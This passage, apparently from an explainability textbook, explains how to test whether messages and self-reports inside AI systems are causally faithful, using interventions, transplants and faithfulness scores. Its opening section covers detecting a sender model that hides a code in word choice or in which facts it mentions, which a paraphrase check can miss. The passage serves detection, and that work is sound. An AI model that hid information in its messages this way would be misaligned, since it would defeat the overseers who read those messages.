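so an approximate 95% interval is 15 ± 5%, or 10% to 20%. This assumes that the 200 cases are independent. If they came from only 20 conversations, the uncertainty could be much greater.

The original wording may have carried a code, but the 30 changes could have other causes. The receiver may choose its answers partly at random, which rerunning the original messages would reveal. Some of the new messages may not mean the same thing as the originals, which people can check. Or the receiver may respond unreliably to phrasing it rarely sees.

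To check the last possibility, that decisions change because the messages look odd, the tester could take another 200 messages, keep all their words and add a clumsy, meaningless phrase to each. Any code in the original words is still there, so if decisions change, oddness is the likely reason. Suppose 24 decisions change, or 12%, compared with 15% in the earlier test. The difference of 3 points has a margin of about ±7, so there is no good evidence of a code. If only four decisions change, the difference is 13 points with a margin of about ±5, and oddness is no longer a good explanation for most of the changes in the earlier test.

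Cheng and colleagues' results show that an unusual message can mislead a tester. On the mathematics problems where the wrong cache worked as well as the right one, they also tried random numbers with the same average and spread as a real cache. The model then solved at most 2 of 500 problems. A tester who had tried only the random numbers would have wrongly concluded that the receiver depended on the message's content.

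When the sender uses several wordings, a better control is to swap them between messages that mean the same thing. The sender described earlier wrote "sofa" or "couch" depending on whether the lamp was on. Swapping the two words produces only familiar sentences, so if decisions change, the choice of word was carrying information.

Rewording a message can leave a hidden code intact. A sender could signal the answer by choosing which of several true facts to mention, and a careful paraphrase would keep the same facts.

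### Training an agent to act on its own reports

In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) trained an agent so that changing its explanation would change its behaviour. The agent moved around a virtual building with five rooms. Each of the four outer rooms contained a duck with a made-up label, such as "dax" or "plork", and the agent earned a reward for collecting the duck it was told to find. It had to remember which duck was where, and the labels were occasionally shuffled.

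A small network read the agent's memory and reported which room it thought each label was in. The team measured the report's faithfulness in two ways:

- *Correlational faithfulness* is how well the report matches the agent's behaviour when nobody interferes.
- *Causal faithfulness* is how often the agent acts on a replaced report. The team inserted a report that the wanted duck was in a randomly chosen room, then checked whether the agent went there next.

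An ordinary report can be correlationally faithful, but the agent doesn't use it as an input, so changing it can't affect behaviour. The team therefore fed the report back into the agent. This hardly helped, because the memory already contained the same information and the agent didn't need the report.

*Causal Self-Talk* gives the agent a reason to use its reports by sometimes resetting its memory to an earlier state during training while keeping the latest report. If the memory is reset to m₀, its state at the start of the episode, the next memory is f(x, z, m₀), where x is the new observation and z is the latest report. The agent has lost what it learned since the start, so it has to get the ducks' locations from the report. The team tried three training goals for this situation: earning rewards, reproducing the memory the agent would have had without the reset, and reproducing its later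 behaviour.

All three versions were far more causally faithful than the ordinary reports when the report listed a room for every label, but the results were weaker when the report was a sentence about one duck. Training on rewards worked best and training on behaviour worked moderately well, but training on memory either disrupted the agent's learning or had little effect.

Roy and colleagues acknowledge an important limit to these results. They had to reset the agent's memory to make it act on a replaced report, so the experiment shows that the agent can follow its report when it has nothing else to go on. In normal use, the agent's memory is intact and it could be relying on that instead. They suggest resetting to more recent memories, so that the agent learns to combine a new report with what it already knows.

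*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) applies a similar idea to networks in general. It trains a network to give the same outputs as a chosen algorithm under interchange interventions. Because the network is trained on this test, the final check should use pairs of inputs that were left out of training.

### What interventions can get wrong

**Changing a message may put the model in a state that never occurs normally.** Its behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it usually works. Transplants help because every message comes from a real run, and Geiger and colleagues' method only interprets internal values that some real input produces. But real messages can still form an impossible combination. For example, transplanting the second count from picture B into picture C gives the model a count of three black dogs out of two dogs. Testers can leave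 out such pairs of pictures or report them separately.

**Other parts can compensate.** If a tester blocks `filter`'s message, a receiver with access to the picture may look for black dogs itself, even if it normally relies on `filter`. The answer then stays the same, and an important message seems irrelevant. The tester can block both paths, but ten paths have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of open and blocked, and blocking several at once makes the model's state more unusual. Another solution is to test with invented facts, as Cheng and colleagues did, because the receiver has no other way to get them.

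**The modules' internal computations remain unexplained.** The tests might show that the answer depends on which boxes `find` selects, but `find` could be detecting leads and collars instead of dogs. Pictures of dogs without leads or collars would reveal that shortcut. Testers can also apply interchange interventions inside a module if they have a hypothesis about what it computes.

Geiger and colleagues tested for such a match in 2021 with BERT, which they had trained to judge how two sentences are logically related. They searched its layers for vectors that behaved like the intermediate steps of a logical algorithm. BERT got 88% of a difficult test right and partly matched the algorithm, while an older kind of network got 46% right and didn't match it. They preferred this method to *probes*, small classifiers that read information from a network's vectors, because a probe can find information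 that the network never uses. Even a successful match only divides one opaque part into smaller opaque parts.

**Explanations that are each faithful may be misleading when combined.** *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) describes a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest x-ray and a doctor's notes. One explanation highlights part of the lungs and another highlights a few words. A reader who sees both could conclude that the model combined the x-ray and the notes, when it may have relied on the notes alone. Agarwal proposes removing one input and checking how the explanation for the other changes. If the diagnosis never depends on the x-ray, the combined explanation is wrong.

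Small errors also accumulate. If each of ten messages has the stated effect 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, all ten will do so only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. Testers can address this by testing the messages together, with transplants from several sources at once, but the number of possible tests grows quickly. In a toy problem from Geiger and colleagues' 2023 paper, each input consists of four shapes, each of three possible kinds, so there are 81 inputs. There are 81² = 6,561 ways to transplant one intermediate result and 81³ = 531,441 ways to transplant two from different sources. For a realistic model, testers can try only a sample of the possible transplants.

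Even a complete test of the messages does not show how people understand them. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* therefore proposes "aligned faithfulness", which also requires the model's actual steps to fit the purpose readers naturally attribute to them. Testing messages against a stated meaning can help only if readers understand the messages that way.

### How faithful is faithful enough?

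Causal abstraction is defined so strictly that a single exception among millions of transplants would make an explanation false. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers studying large language models can be seen as aiming for an approximate version instead.

Geiger and colleagues turn this into a score. Computing it requires choosing how to compare the network's result with the explanation's, which interventions to test and how often, and how to combine the results, for instance by averaging them. If higher scores mean closer agreement, the explanation counts as approximately true when its score is above a chosen threshold. A faithfulness score means little without a description of what was tested, because the choice of interventions can change the score a great deal. In the dogs example, the false explanation scored 62.5% on all 16 transplants but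 zero on the six that should have changed the answer.

Scores can also detect effects too small to change a decision. *LIFT* (2025) measures how much a reasoning step matters by replacing it and calculating

log p(answer with the original steps) − log p(answer with one step replaced).

If the answer's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the score is log(0.9/0.6) ≈ 0.41, even though the model would still give the same answer. This test also needs the control for unusual messages, because a replacement could lower the probability just by being unusual.

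A claim that a message has *no* effect also needs a threshold, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Before looking at their results, Cheng and colleagues decided to call an effect negligible if it was smaller than 2.8 points, the average gain that LatentMAS's developers had reported. They showed that, for the models in one family, the difference between right and wrong messages on ordinary tests was within that margin. For a model from another family, they found no advantage for the right message, but the results weren't precise enough to call the difference negligible.

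A doctor still can't tell from an average whether the explanation for one patient can be trusted. Even if 90% of transplants have the required effect, this patient's case may be among the other 10%. Once the model is built, the same tests take little computation to run on a single decision. Software could change the "bone spur" message for this patient, then separately replace it with an equivalent one, and show the doctor whether the diagnosis changes in each case.
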